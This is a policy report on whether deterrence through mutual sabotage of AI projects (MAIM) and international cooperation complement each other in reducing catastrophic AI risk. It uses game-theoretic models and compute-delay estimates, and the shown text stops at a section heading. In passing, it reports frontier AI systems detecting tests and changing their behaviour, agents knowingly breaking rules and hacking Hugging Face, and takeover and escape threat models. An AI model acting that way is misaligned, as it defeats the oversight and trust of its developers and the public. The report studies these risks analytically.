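# Deterrence and Cooperation in Managing Frontier AI Risk: Do They Complement or Undermine Each Other?

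## The hypothesis and the terms it uses

States that compete over artificial intelligence can restrain one another in two broad ways, deterrence and cooperation. Deterrence keeps a rival from taking an action by making it expect that the action would fail or leave it worse off. Cooperation is agreed joint action, from shared safety research to binding limits on development. Both matter for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, because many researchers fear that such systems could cause a global catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggested that the two may complement each other. A government might nevertheless think it has to choose between them, because deterrence relies on threats and cooperation relies on agreement.

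Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum propose in a few sentences that deterrence and cooperation could make each other more valuable. Deterrence would delay the most dangerous systems, leaving more time to find and enact solutions to the technical and social problems those systems raise. Cooperation would improve the chance of finding solutions in any given period. They call this a hopeful possibility and warn that deterrence has serious dangers of its own and could undermine most cooperation if it created enough hostility. They firmly recommend cooperation, but they write of deterrence, "We hence do not currently know whether it is advisable as a strategy."

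They don't estimate how much time deterrence would gain or how much hostility it would cause. Their paper appeared as a preprint in July 2025. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) returns to the subject and still lists it as unpublished.

### Why states might race

The hypothesis is a response to the fear that rival states will rush to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in all cognitive domains. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In this report, a state is racing when it develops AI mainly to reach AGI before its rivals. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's.

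Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, say the case for it rests on four assumptions. The first is that AGI is feasible soon. The second is that a state gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate every rival, if it controls AGI and its competitors do not. The third is that national security and prosperity depend on who holds that advantage. The fourth is that some other state is already racing or probably will race.

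AGI could lead to domination through its effects on the economy. It could automate most or all labour, and large groups of AGI systems could speed up science and industry. The resulting economic and technological superiority would turn into military superiority. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two grades of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also upset the nuclear balance, for instance by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, and leave its rivals subject to its will.

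It is uncertain whether AGI would deliver this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that domination would require a very large lead, which is hard to build when a rival can steal a model or sabotage the project developing it. But a mistaken belief can lead a government to race as easily as a true one. RAND, an American research organisation, therefore models the AGI race as one in which states weigh the perceived benefit of moving first against the perceived risks, including uncontrolled AI, misuse and war between great powers.

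*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that Dung co-wrote, works out when such calculations favour restraint. In its model, two states each choose to race, at an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. They are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. If they consider losing control of AI bad enough, each does better by pausing, whatever the other does. In a middle range, both would rather pause together than race together, but each fears that the other will win if it pauses alone. Either a threat against a state that races alone or a trustworthy agreement could ease this fear, which is one reason to think deterrence and cooperation might serve the same end.

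It is not clear that a race has begun. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which a government intent on racing would be unlikely to do. They worry that American talk of a race could start one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum helped write this assessment, so it elaborates on their earlier view and is not an independent check on it.

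Researchers also disagree about how near AGI is, though the systems of 2026 make the fear easier to understand. Rendall and colleagues report that frontier systems can frequently tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour accordingly, citing sources that include OpenAI's 2026 safety document for its model GPT-6 Astra. They also see evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. They cite August 2026 reports by OpenAI and METR, an organisation that tests frontier systems, on an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They add that coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering, which is arguably an early stage of AI speeding up its own development. This last point may matter most for the politics of racing, because a lead in AI could grow quickly if it helped the leader develop AI faster.

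### Five catastrophic risks and two kinds of solution

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a risk catastrophic if it is the chance of an event that kills at least 100 million people or has comparable moral weight. They name five, all of which they expect racing to make worse:

- Takeover through misaligned AGI: developers create AGI with goals at odds with human values, and it gathers power and resources in pursuit of those goals until humans can no longer stop it.
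- Misuse of aligned AGI: a group or an individual gains control of an obedient AGI and uses it to dominate the world for malevolent ends.
- Preventive war: a state attacks a rival to keep it from obtaining AGI and the dominance that might follow.
- Accumulative catastrophe: rapid advances in AI cause one disruption after another, until weakened societies suffer a cascading breakdown from which they cannot recover.
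- Gradual takeover by aligned AGI: each system does what its users want, but competition pushes people to hand over more and more power, until human beings no longer control the institutions they live under.

These risks rest on different assumptions, so someone who thinks a misaligned machine is very unlikely to take over still has to consider the other four. Any of the five could also occur long after the first AGI is built.

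The list shows why the hypothesis refers to social as well as technical solutions. Technical solutions are methods that make AI systems reliably act as intended and show whether they do, such as an alignment audit, in which researchers test a model for hidden objectives. Such work could remove the danger of misaligned takeover, but it would not by itself stop a dictator who has an obedient AGI or a frightened government that has missiles. Addressing those dangers requires social solutions, meaning laws, institutions, agreements and adaptations that reduce AI risk without relying only on the model's design. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of an agreement between China and the United States that removes the incentive for the loser of an AGI race to start a preventive war.

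Extra time may help alignment research and policymaking unequally. Alignment researchers learn partly by studying more capable systems, so a halt in frontier development could slow their work too. The benefit of delay is clearer for legislation and public deliberation, which take time however capable AI systems are.

### Deterrence, cooperation and the border between them

A state can deter a rival by denial, convincing it that its project will fail, or by punishment, convincing it that the project will bring it more harm than benefit even if it succeeds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have in mind mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a regime proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues in which states expect any bid for AI dominance to be met with sabotage. MAIM includes both kinds of threat. For example, a state can deter by denial if its hackers can quietly degrade a training run so that the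 finished model disappoints, and by punishment if it threatens a rival's assets outside the AI sector.

Denial requires access to the project, which better security can block, while punishment does not require access but extends the dispute beyond AI. Both deter through the expectation of a response, so if a state strikes a data centre, deterrence has failed on that occasion, even if the strike stops the project and makes later threats more believable.

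Cooperation covers a wider range. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's examples include joint work on safety techniques, preventing severe misuse and helping societies adapt, as well as mandatory safety tests and a collective decision not to build AGI for now. Many of these are largely independent, so two states could develop a testing method together while refusing all limits on capability.

The more demanding agreements need verification and enforcement. Verification shows whether a party is keeping an agreement, for example by monitoring the large computing clusters on which developers train frontier models. Enforcement penalizes violations, for example with severe economic sanctions, or makes them futile. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that concrete proposals for enforcing an AI agreement are scarce.

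Assurance is a credible promise that a rival who complies will not be harmed anyway. They do not develop it as a separate idea, but their account of preventive war depends on it, since war is more plausible when a state cannot credibly commit to not using AGI for domination. Threats also depend on assurance, because a government that expects sabotage whatever it does gains nothing by holding back.

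Enforcement closely resembles deterrence, since both make a rival expect to lose by acting. The difference is that enforcement backs a rule the parties consented to, whereas deterrence can back a line that one state drew by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues blur this distinction by including inspections and joint off-switches among the means of stabilising MAIM, and by expecting states to break any treaty that has no threat of force behind it. If that is right, serious cooperation already includes some deterrence, and the claim that the two complement each other is partly true by definition. The hypothesis is substantive only for threats that states make outside any agreement.

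### Three questions inside the hypothesis

Two measures are complements if each raises the value of adding the other, and substitutes if each lowers it. That definition settles less than it seems to, because a government deciding what to do needs answers to three questions:

- Does extra time make cooperation more valuable, and does cooperation make extra time more valuable?
- Does practising deterrence change how much cooperation states can get, and does practising cooperation change how much deterrence they can keep?
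- Is deterrence worth its own dangers?

The premise that more time before AGI would reduce risk is itself open to dispute. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the danger stems largely from the long period of technological ambiguity before AGI arrives, when states are more likely to miscalculate. On that view, a delay could prolong the most dangerous phase. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that the danger comes from speed, which leads developers to cut corners and makes accidents, misuse and violent conflict more likely.

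The supply of cooperation is a separate question, because cooperation can become more valuable and harder to get at the same time. Threats may make a rival too hostile to share research or admit inspectors. But they may also increase cooperation. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand transparency from one another.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that threats against AI projects could escalate to nuclear war. A race could too, and they say they cannot determine which carries the higher risk.

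An example with invented numbers shows how the answers can differ. Suppose that dangerous systems will arrive in ten years, and that each year until then adds 3 percentage points to the chance of having adequate solutions in time, for a total of 30%. Deterrence delays those systems by two years, which raises the total to 36%. Cooperation doubles the yearly gain, which gives 60% over ten years and 72% over twelve. Deterrence therefore adds 6 points without cooperation and 12 points with it, so the two are complements and the answer to the question about value is yes.

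If deterrence also brings a risk of war as bad as losing 15 points, it causes a net loss of 9 points without cooperation and 3 points with it, so cooperation makes deterrence less harmful but still not worthwhile. If the risk of war were only as bad as losing 10 points, deterrence would bring a net gain of 2 points with cooperation but still a net loss without it. These results assume that cooperation survives the threats. If it does not, the figure falls from the 60% that cooperation offers alone to the 36% that deterrence offers alone, even before subtracting the risk of war.

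## How the threat of sabotage is meant to deter

Deterrence can delay the most dangerous AI systems only if governments believe that their rivals would stop them from building such systems. MAIM, the regime of expected sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in March 2025, is the most widely discussed account of why they might believe this. In this account, a state sees a rival approaching superintelligence, concludes that its own survival is in danger, and can disable the rival's project. The rival knows this and expects to lose the project before benefiting from it, so it holds back and nobody has to sabotage anything.

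A rival that builds a superintelligence could use it to dominate every other state, or could lose control of it and bring disaster on everyone. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the original paper, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that a likely loss of control would alarm even the developer's allies. They also doubt that promises would calm anyone. Russia, for example, would take little comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

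They think states already have the means to act on such fears. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A developer could reduce these weaknesses, but only with time and money it would otherwise spend on getting ahead.

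MAIM is both a prediction and a recommendation, which has confused the debate about it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the two. The prediction is that sabotage, or the threat of it, will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The recommendation is that the United States and China should raise their capabilities slowly and together while each remains able to sabotage the other. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the resulting world too dangerous to encourage. But if the prediction is badly wrong, the recommendation is of little use, because threats that states ignore won't slow development.

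### The ladder and its upkeep

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange a state's options on an escalation ladder. The lowest rung is espionage to learn how far a rival has got. The next is covert sabotage, which sets a project back without anyone admitting responsibility, followed by open cyberattack. Physical strikes on data centres or their power supply are higher still, and the top rung is wider hostilities against assets unrelated to AI.

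In *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis gives two reasons a state could start with mild measures. They leave the rival a chance to back down, and a state that doubts whether they will work can try them before it turns to severe ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect this arrangement to stay stable on its own. They want states to make the escalation ladder clear to one another, so that a government that suffers a limited act of sabotage does not mistake it for the start of a war. They want developers to build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. States should also, in their view, distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary uses of AI, so that a company running a medical chatbot need not fear sabotage.

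Their request that states refrain from hardening their AI projects against attack is harder to accept. Hendrycks and Khoja ask only that states avoid protection that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. The request is meant to keep projects within reach of cyberattack and covert sabotage, so that rivals have options short of missiles. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if frontier projects became very resistant to these methods, deterrence would rest on the threat of ballistic attack alone, which would be dangerously unstable. According to Delaney, someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should therefore want the United States to forgo the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see its projects and disrupt them without missiles.

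It would be strange to ask a government that regards AI as its most valuable technology to leave its AI projects open to sabotage by a rival state. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous AI away from criminals and terrorists, who might use the same openings.

Several analysts at RAND recommend the opposite. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, while each disperses, conceals and defends its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Under these proposals a state feels safe because it could withstand an attack, whereas under MAIM it feels safe because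 it could successfully attack its rival. A government can't fully pursue both, and if it follows the RAND analysts, its rivals' threats of sabotage will deter it less.

### Why intelligence recursion is the redline

States need some idea of what would provoke sabotage. The main redline Hendrycks and colleagues propose is intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. They distinguish this from human researchers' current use of AI as an aid.

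They choose recursion partly because it could turn a small lead into a large one. A country six months behind is in little danger while progress is steady, but it might never catch up if its rival began doing years of research in a month. People would also supervise AI development least during recursion, so the risk of losing control would rise along with the risk of domination. Finally, recursion is an activity that spies or inspectors might recognise, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threat to respond to "AGI" would be too vague to shape anyone's behaviour.

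But research becomes automated gradually. Developers already rely on coding agents, and no obvious moment separates heavy assistance from full autonomy. A state could advance in steps so small that none seems to justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami-slicing. It also cannot easily avoid approaching the line while improving its AI in other ways. MIRI's critique notes that a model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, whether or not its developer intended this.

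Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a redline need not be precise. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have never said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Courts likewise enforce imprecise standards, such as laws that require people to act "reasonably".

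This point is fair for deterrence in general but applies less well to AI research. A state gives up almost nothing by not attacking a power grid, so it has no reason to test the limit. AI companies profit from each step towards automated research. Under a vague redline they have good reason to keep going until somebody stops them, and the states involved may learn where the line was only when one of them acts. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that early, limited sabotage might be needed to communicate the line.

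### Pre-emption in place of retaliation

MAIM is less like mutual assured destruction than its name suggests. Mutual assured destruction deters two nuclear powers from attacking each other because either would suffer devastating retaliation. Under MAIM, a state acts first, to stop its rival from completing an AI project. Mazarr says this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that the structure differs and compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

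In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective. They find that MAIM lacks four of them and that the other three are uncertain. Hendrycks and Khoja have some answer to each point, although they reject the comparison with nuclear deterrence as a test of MAIM.

| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney on MAIM | Hendrycks and Khoja in reply |
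|---|---|---|
| A clear redline | Missing, because AI advances gradually | Recursion is a usable redline, and vague ones can also deter |
| Warning of an attack | Missing, because developers could hide or disperse projects | States can adopt transparency and inspections |
| Knowledge of who attacked | Missing, because AI could help attackers disguise themselves | Unnecessary |
| Forces that survive a first strike | Uncertain | Unnecessary |
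| A response that almost certainly works | Uncertain, because developers could rebuild or relocate | Projects are vulnerable now, and protection is slow and costly |
| Weapons that stay under control | Uncertain, because an AI system might escape | The risk of escape gives states another reason to intervene |
| Shared understanding of the situation | Missing so far | Security analysts already see the stakes, and norms will adapt |

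The claim that MAIM can do without retaliation matters most, because a later model suggests that the lack of it is fatal to deterrence. In Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, two states compete to deploy AGI. Deployment costs *I*. With probability π the AGI is aligned and yields a prize *V*, of which the state that came second gets a share *S*. With probability 1 − π it is misaligned, and each state suffers a loss of *D*. The expected payoffs are:

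- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines because a catastrophe harms both states whoever causes it, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead once *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π), however bad the catastrophe would be. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π). Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", because a state in it deploys AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so.

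In an invented example, deployment costs 10, the chance of alignment is 50%, a catastrophe brings a loss of 200, and the follower gets nothing. A state will then want to lead once the prize reaches 20, but deployment is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 220. If the loss from a catastrophe rises to 400, the threshold for worthwhile deployment rises to 420, while the threshold for wanting to lead stays at 20. The greater danger therefore enlarges the suicide region without making any state less willing to lead.

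Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that waits survives because its enemy fears a second strike. Waiting has a payoff of zero, so a more destructive war raises the prize needed to justify attacking. If π is now the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, the same numbers put that threshold at 220, and it rises with *D*. Waiting does not protect a state in this way in the AGI race. The follower cannot strike back at a rival whose aligned AGI dominates it, and a misaligned AGI ruins both states. Roussel and colleagues found that enough fear of losing control could make each state pause, but in their model a state that pauses avoids some of the risk, whereas Tan assumes that the rival will go ahead.

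Hendrycks and Khoja wrote before this model appeared, but their reply to Wildeford and Delaney is relevant to it. They say MAIM does not need a second strike because states disable a threatening project before its developer can use it. They say it does not need attribution either, because a developer who expects to lose the project has reason to hold back no matter who would carry out the sabotage.

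In Tan's payoffs the follower cannot sabotage the leader. Suppose it could disable the leader's project before deployment with probability *q*. If the follower's share is zero, the prize needed to tempt a leader rises from *I* / π to *I* / ((1 − *q*)π). With the numbers above, sabotage that works half the time raises it only from 20 to 40. At 90% it becomes 200, and at 99% it becomes 2,000. The size of the catastrophe still makes no difference to this threshold. Sabotage could therefore restrain a race even if retaliation were impossible, but it would have to be very reliable.

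The argument about attribution also has a weakness, because Hendrycks and Khoja want sabotage to communicate the redline as well as stop a rival's project. Covert sabotage can destroy a project as effectively as an acknowledged attack, but it may fail to communicate the redline. If a developer can't tell sabotage from an ordinary malfunction, or doesn't know who did it, it learns little about what it should stop doing.

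### Whether a state could disable a rival's project

Within days of the original paper, RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat of sabotage is not credible. Mazarr has since restated this view, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

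Hendrycks and Khoja picture the target of sabotage as a few enormous data centres that are hard to hide, while Mazarr pictures it as a whole industry. Both could be right, because a state may need to disable only the site where a training run takes place to interrupt it, but most of the possible replacement sites to keep a determined country from trying again elsewhere. MAIM is far more plausible if a frontier project needs an irreplaceable facility than if the developer can move to another one.

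The MIRI critique is sceptical that sabotage would work against even a single project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice interference and return to an earlier version. Attacks that physically damage equipment through software are hard to extend across many sites with different hardware and operators. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those within its reach. Abecassis also reports that in tabletop exercises about an AI race, teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged and slowed each other, but he had yet to see espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development. As he says, the sample is limited, and such games depend on what their designers believe about sabotage.

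A state might prevent a rival from dominating it without halting the rival's AI development. Delaney suggests that China could tamper with American models, or merely claim to have done so, and leave Washington unable to trust them for military purposes. A reader commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay argued that stealing a model counts as a kind of maiming, since it narrows the gap between the two states. These are reasonable ways to prevent domination, but they are less useful for delaying dangerous AI, because after a theft two states have the dangerous system.

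AI progress will also change how feasible sabotage is, but not necessarily in the attacker's favour, because defenders can use AI too. In Perry World House's collection, James Fearon presumes that a leap in cyber offence would bring a leap in defence, including the ability to find and close weaknesses quickly, and he considers the net effect unclear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better AI surveillance to make covert sabotage increasingly difficult. The lower rungs could therefore become less useful as the projects become more dangerous.

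### Whether the threat would make a rival stop

Even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter a rival. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so it has little reason to stop.

The strength of this objection depends on how likely sabotage is to succeed. Using invented numbers again, suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a state, that trying costs 10, and that sabotage destroys the project but does no further harm. If holding back is worth nothing, the state does better by trying as long as the chance of successful sabotage is below 90%.

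Hendrycks and Khoja reply, in effect, that a state gains something by holding back. The threat concerns especially risky methods such as recursion, so a state that complies can continue to develop AI by slower ones. If this slower development is worth 20, a 70% chance of sabotage is enough to deter. This is a good answer, and it shows why the distinction between destabilising projects and ordinary use matters. A state that expects its rivals to attack all its advanced AI has little reason to comply.

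A saboteur could also threaten to do harm outside the project. If that harm meant a further loss of 30 for the developer, the required chance of success would fall further, to about 54%. But the threat would then partly be one of punishment, which is more likely to escalate than denial, according to the MIRI critique. Abecassis suspects that MAIM would end up depending on punishment, because sabotage probably cannot guarantee failure and the prize is so large. He accepts that cautious leaders might hold back even when the average outcome favours trying, since they would risk losing a huge investment or starting a wider conflict.

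Hendrycks and Khoja also think MAIM would help against a state that raced despite the threat of sabotage. Such a state would have to spend resources on protection, which would slow its research. By refusing to negotiate while others escalated, it would also reveal its intentions and make stronger measures easier to justify. They may be right, but by then deterrence would have failed and a campaign of sabotage would be under way.

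Two sources give some grounds for expecting such a campaign. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest, played once, both countries would grow most by cooperating, yet mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Like the tabletop exercises, this suggests that states might routinely sabotage each other while continuing their own projects. Karl Mueller makes a related argument in Perry World House's collection, that even a tiny chance of success may justify an attack that costs very little. Routine sabotage could still slow AI down, but the two states would then live with constant hostile acts instead of the restraint that MAIM is meant to produce.

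### Whether governments would see the danger and act

MAIM also requires a government to recognise that a rival's AI project threatens it, and then to accept the risk of attacking a powerful country. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments would do either. In April 2025 China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal an American model, so its leaders had little reason to expect sudden domination. Governments also regard training AI systems as normal business and missile strikes on data centres as outrageous. Sabotage could also provoke severe retaliation. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike, and China's leaders might prefer to risk American superintelligence than to risk nuclear retaliation.

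States might be right to stay calm about a rival's lead in AI. Fearon argues that AGI will not free any state from the fear of nuclear weapons. A country can protect its arsenal with decoys, alternative delivery systems and computers disconnected from outside networks, and an attacker could never test a disarming strike under real conditions. If he is right, a rival's lead is unpleasant but survivable, and states have less reason to run great risks to prevent it.

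Mueller replies that leaders' beliefs will matter more than the truth. But those beliefs could either strengthen or weaken the motive for sabotage. China might be content to let the Americans develop the technology first, copy it through espionage and then put it to better use. Mazarr reports that most accounts of official Chinese views describe a gradual competition in which adopting AI matters as much as having the most capable models.

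Hendrycks and Khoja expect more foresight from security services. They say that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on foreign AI, and that military cyber units prepare ways to disrupt rivals' technology even when the stakes are low. They also argue that norms can change, since nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their case is persuasive for the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, which resemble what states already do, but less so for physical strikes, because having a military plan doesn't mean a political leader will use it.

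Delaney tries to put numbers on the whole argument. He reduces it to three claims, taking China as the potential saboteur, and estimates the chance of each on the assumption that the previous ones hold:

- China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- China will respond with attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
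- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of about 25% that MAIM will describe what happens. The figures are one analyst's judgement, and modest changes to them make a large difference. If each claim were 80% likely, the result would be 51%. The chance that fear of sabotage restrains Washington could be somewhat higher than Delaney's estimate, because his second claim requires China to actually attack, whereas a perfect deterrent would never have to be used. He recognises that the United States might choose not to race if it expected such attacks and expected to yield to them, but his calculation leaves this case out.

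### Whether there would be time to respond

If a state chooses recursion as its redline, it responds very late. According to the MIRI critique, some researchers find it plausible that a recursion could move too fast for a rival to identify it and react. Mazarr adds that if a state reached superintelligence before its rivals struck, it could block their attack, so the threat would reward the fastest state even though it is meant to discourage racing.

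Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, long enough to intervene. Delaney agrees that a rival would probably notice in time if the process took that long. But he points out that a very slow process would also undermine MAIM, because the rival could keep up and would not need to attack. MAIM therefore depends on recursion being fast enough to alarm a rival but slow enough for the rival to respond. Nobody has yet observed a full recursion, so there is little evidence on whether it would proceed at that pace. A rival that detects the project late would also have less time to act, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) contends that detection would be harder than MAIM's proponents allow.

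Abecassis would solve the problem by moving the redline much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. States can monitor factories and large buildings more easily than research methods, and they would have more time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja are open to earlier redlines if recursion proves too late, provided that inspections make them enforceable. But a limit on chips or computing power restricts useful AI as well as dangerous AI. A government would give up more by accepting such a limit than by renouncing only recursion, so persuading it would take a stronger threat or a better offer.

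## The time deterrence could buy and the dangers it adds

A government that takes threats of sabotage seriously could still make progress in AI, because sabotage can stop only some kinds of work. A large training run is the easiest target because it needs many chips and a lot of electricity, usually in a few buildings that a rival can find. Work on better algorithms is much harder to stop. A small team can discover one on modest equipment, and no attack can remove the idea once it has spread.

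Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence to slow AI progress but not halt it permanently, because better algorithms and chips do not depend on large clusters in particular places. As both improve, and as developers learn to spread training over many sites, nobody will need a big data centre to go beyond today's frontier. Hendrycks and Khoja don't promise a permanent halt either, but they hope MAIM will delay superintelligence for some years, until states can move to deterrence based on verification.

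Chips are a partial exception, because a state could attack the factories that make them. Rendall and colleagues note that Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an attack there could slow hardware progress everywhere. But Taiwan's disputed status already raises fears of a war between China and the United States, and sabotage on that scale would be very hard to contain.

### How long a hidden project would need

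The length of the delay depends on how much computing power a hidden project lacks and how quickly its methods improve. Suppose that a dangerous system needs computing power *C* at today's efficiency, and that a project which rivals cannot find or disable has a smaller amount, *c*. If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, the same system needs only *C*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. The hidden project catches up when this requirement has fallen to *c*:

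*t* = ln(*C*/*c*) / ln(*g*)

For example, if the system would need a million chips today and the hidden project has 10,000, *C*/*c* is 100. The table shows how many years the project needs at that ratio and two others.

| Yearly growth in efficiency (*g*) | *C*/*c* = 10 | *C*/*c* = 100 | *C*/*c* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

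It is very uncertain which row is closest to the truth. The lower values of *g* are in line with estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and the higher ones with a December 2025 analysis from MIRI. Across this twentyfold range in *g*, the delay varies from barely long enough to negotiate a treaty to long enough to cover a full presidential term.

An estimate of *g* based on the falling cost of matching existing models may overstate how fast a hidden project would advance under a working deterrence regime. Matching an existing model is easier than building the first of its kind, partly because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, a follower can distil the leader's model by training its own system on that model's outputs. The hidden project would have no stronger model to copy, because the regime exists to stop anyone from building one.

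A halt to large experiments might itself lower *g*, because researchers find better methods partly by trial and error, and some improvements may become apparent only in large training runs. If a halt reduced *g* from 6 to 3, the delay at a ratio of 100 would grow from 2.6 years to 4.2. If it reduced *g* to 1.5, the delay would exceed eleven years. But a halt could also raise *g*, since companies that could no longer compete by building bigger models might put their researchers and AI coding agents to work on efficiency. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assume that algorithmic progress does not depend on big clusters. This is prudent for planning, but it may lead them to underestimate what a halt would achieve.

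The hidden project's computing power could grow, although the formula assumes it stays fixed. If its chips doubled in performance every year while *g* was 3, it would catch up in 2.6 years instead of 4.2. If it could link ten hidden sites of equal size without losing efficiency, *c* would rise tenfold and the wait would fall from 4.2 years to 2.1. But rivals might find and sabotage the project, which would lengthen the wait.

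Only part of this time is a gain, because the dangerous system would take some time to arrive even without deterrence. If *g* is 3, an open project that has a tenth of the computing power it needs and triples its supply every year would succeed after about one year, so deterrence would gain roughly three years, not 4.2. If *g* is 60, the gain would be about eight months.

States could try to prolong the delay by threatening smaller and smaller projects. With *g* at 3, a system that needs a million chips today would need about 12,000 after four years and about 150 after eight. By then the regime would have to find projects that fit in a single room. Efficiency may not keep growing this fast for that long, but if it does, a limit on large data centres would eventually have to cover ordinary computing. Few governments would accept such a limit, and none could easily enforce it.

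### How the delay might end

While the regime lasts, companies can keep buying chips for permitted uses, such as running existing models for customers, and researchers can keep finding better methods. Developers could combine these gains as soon as the regime failed. Suppose the regime holds for two years, *g* is 3, and the stock of chips available for training doubles each year. The first unrestricted training run could then use four times as many chips, each nine times as productive, giving it 36 times as much effective compute. If *g* were 6, it would have 144 times as much.

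Without the regime, developers would have spread this growth over several generations of models, and researchers could have studied each one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar argument against racing. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to work with the systems at each level of capability, so they will have made less progress on safety by the time the next level arrives. With a sudden jump, researchers get no time with the levels that developers skip, though they get more time with the systems that preceded the halt. How much that helps depends on whether lessons from weaker systems still apply to much stronger ones, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say is often hard to tell.

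Faster growth in efficiency shortens the delay but does not reduce the eventual jump in efficiency. If the regime lasts until a hidden project catches up, methods will by then have improved by the factor *C*/*c*, whatever the value of *g*. At a ratio of 100, methods would become a hundred times as efficient in 4.2 years if *g* is 3, and in 1.1 years if it is 60. The shorter delay would leave less time for chips to accumulate, but also less time for governments and researchers to prepare.

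States could avoid a sudden jump in AI capabilities by relaxing the limits gradually, but they would have to agree on how. A regime that rests only on threats is more likely to end because states quarrel or one of them breaks the limits. The state with the most chips could then make the largest jump, which would give its rivals a reason to strike beforehand.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence most deserves consideration if there is strong evidence that an AI catastrophe, or a rival's decisive strategic advantage, is imminent. This is sensible because the dangers of deterrence are easier to justify when the alternative is disaster. But by then the leading developers would already have most of the chips and methods they needed, and they could finish soon after the threats stopped working.

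### Paths from sabotage to war

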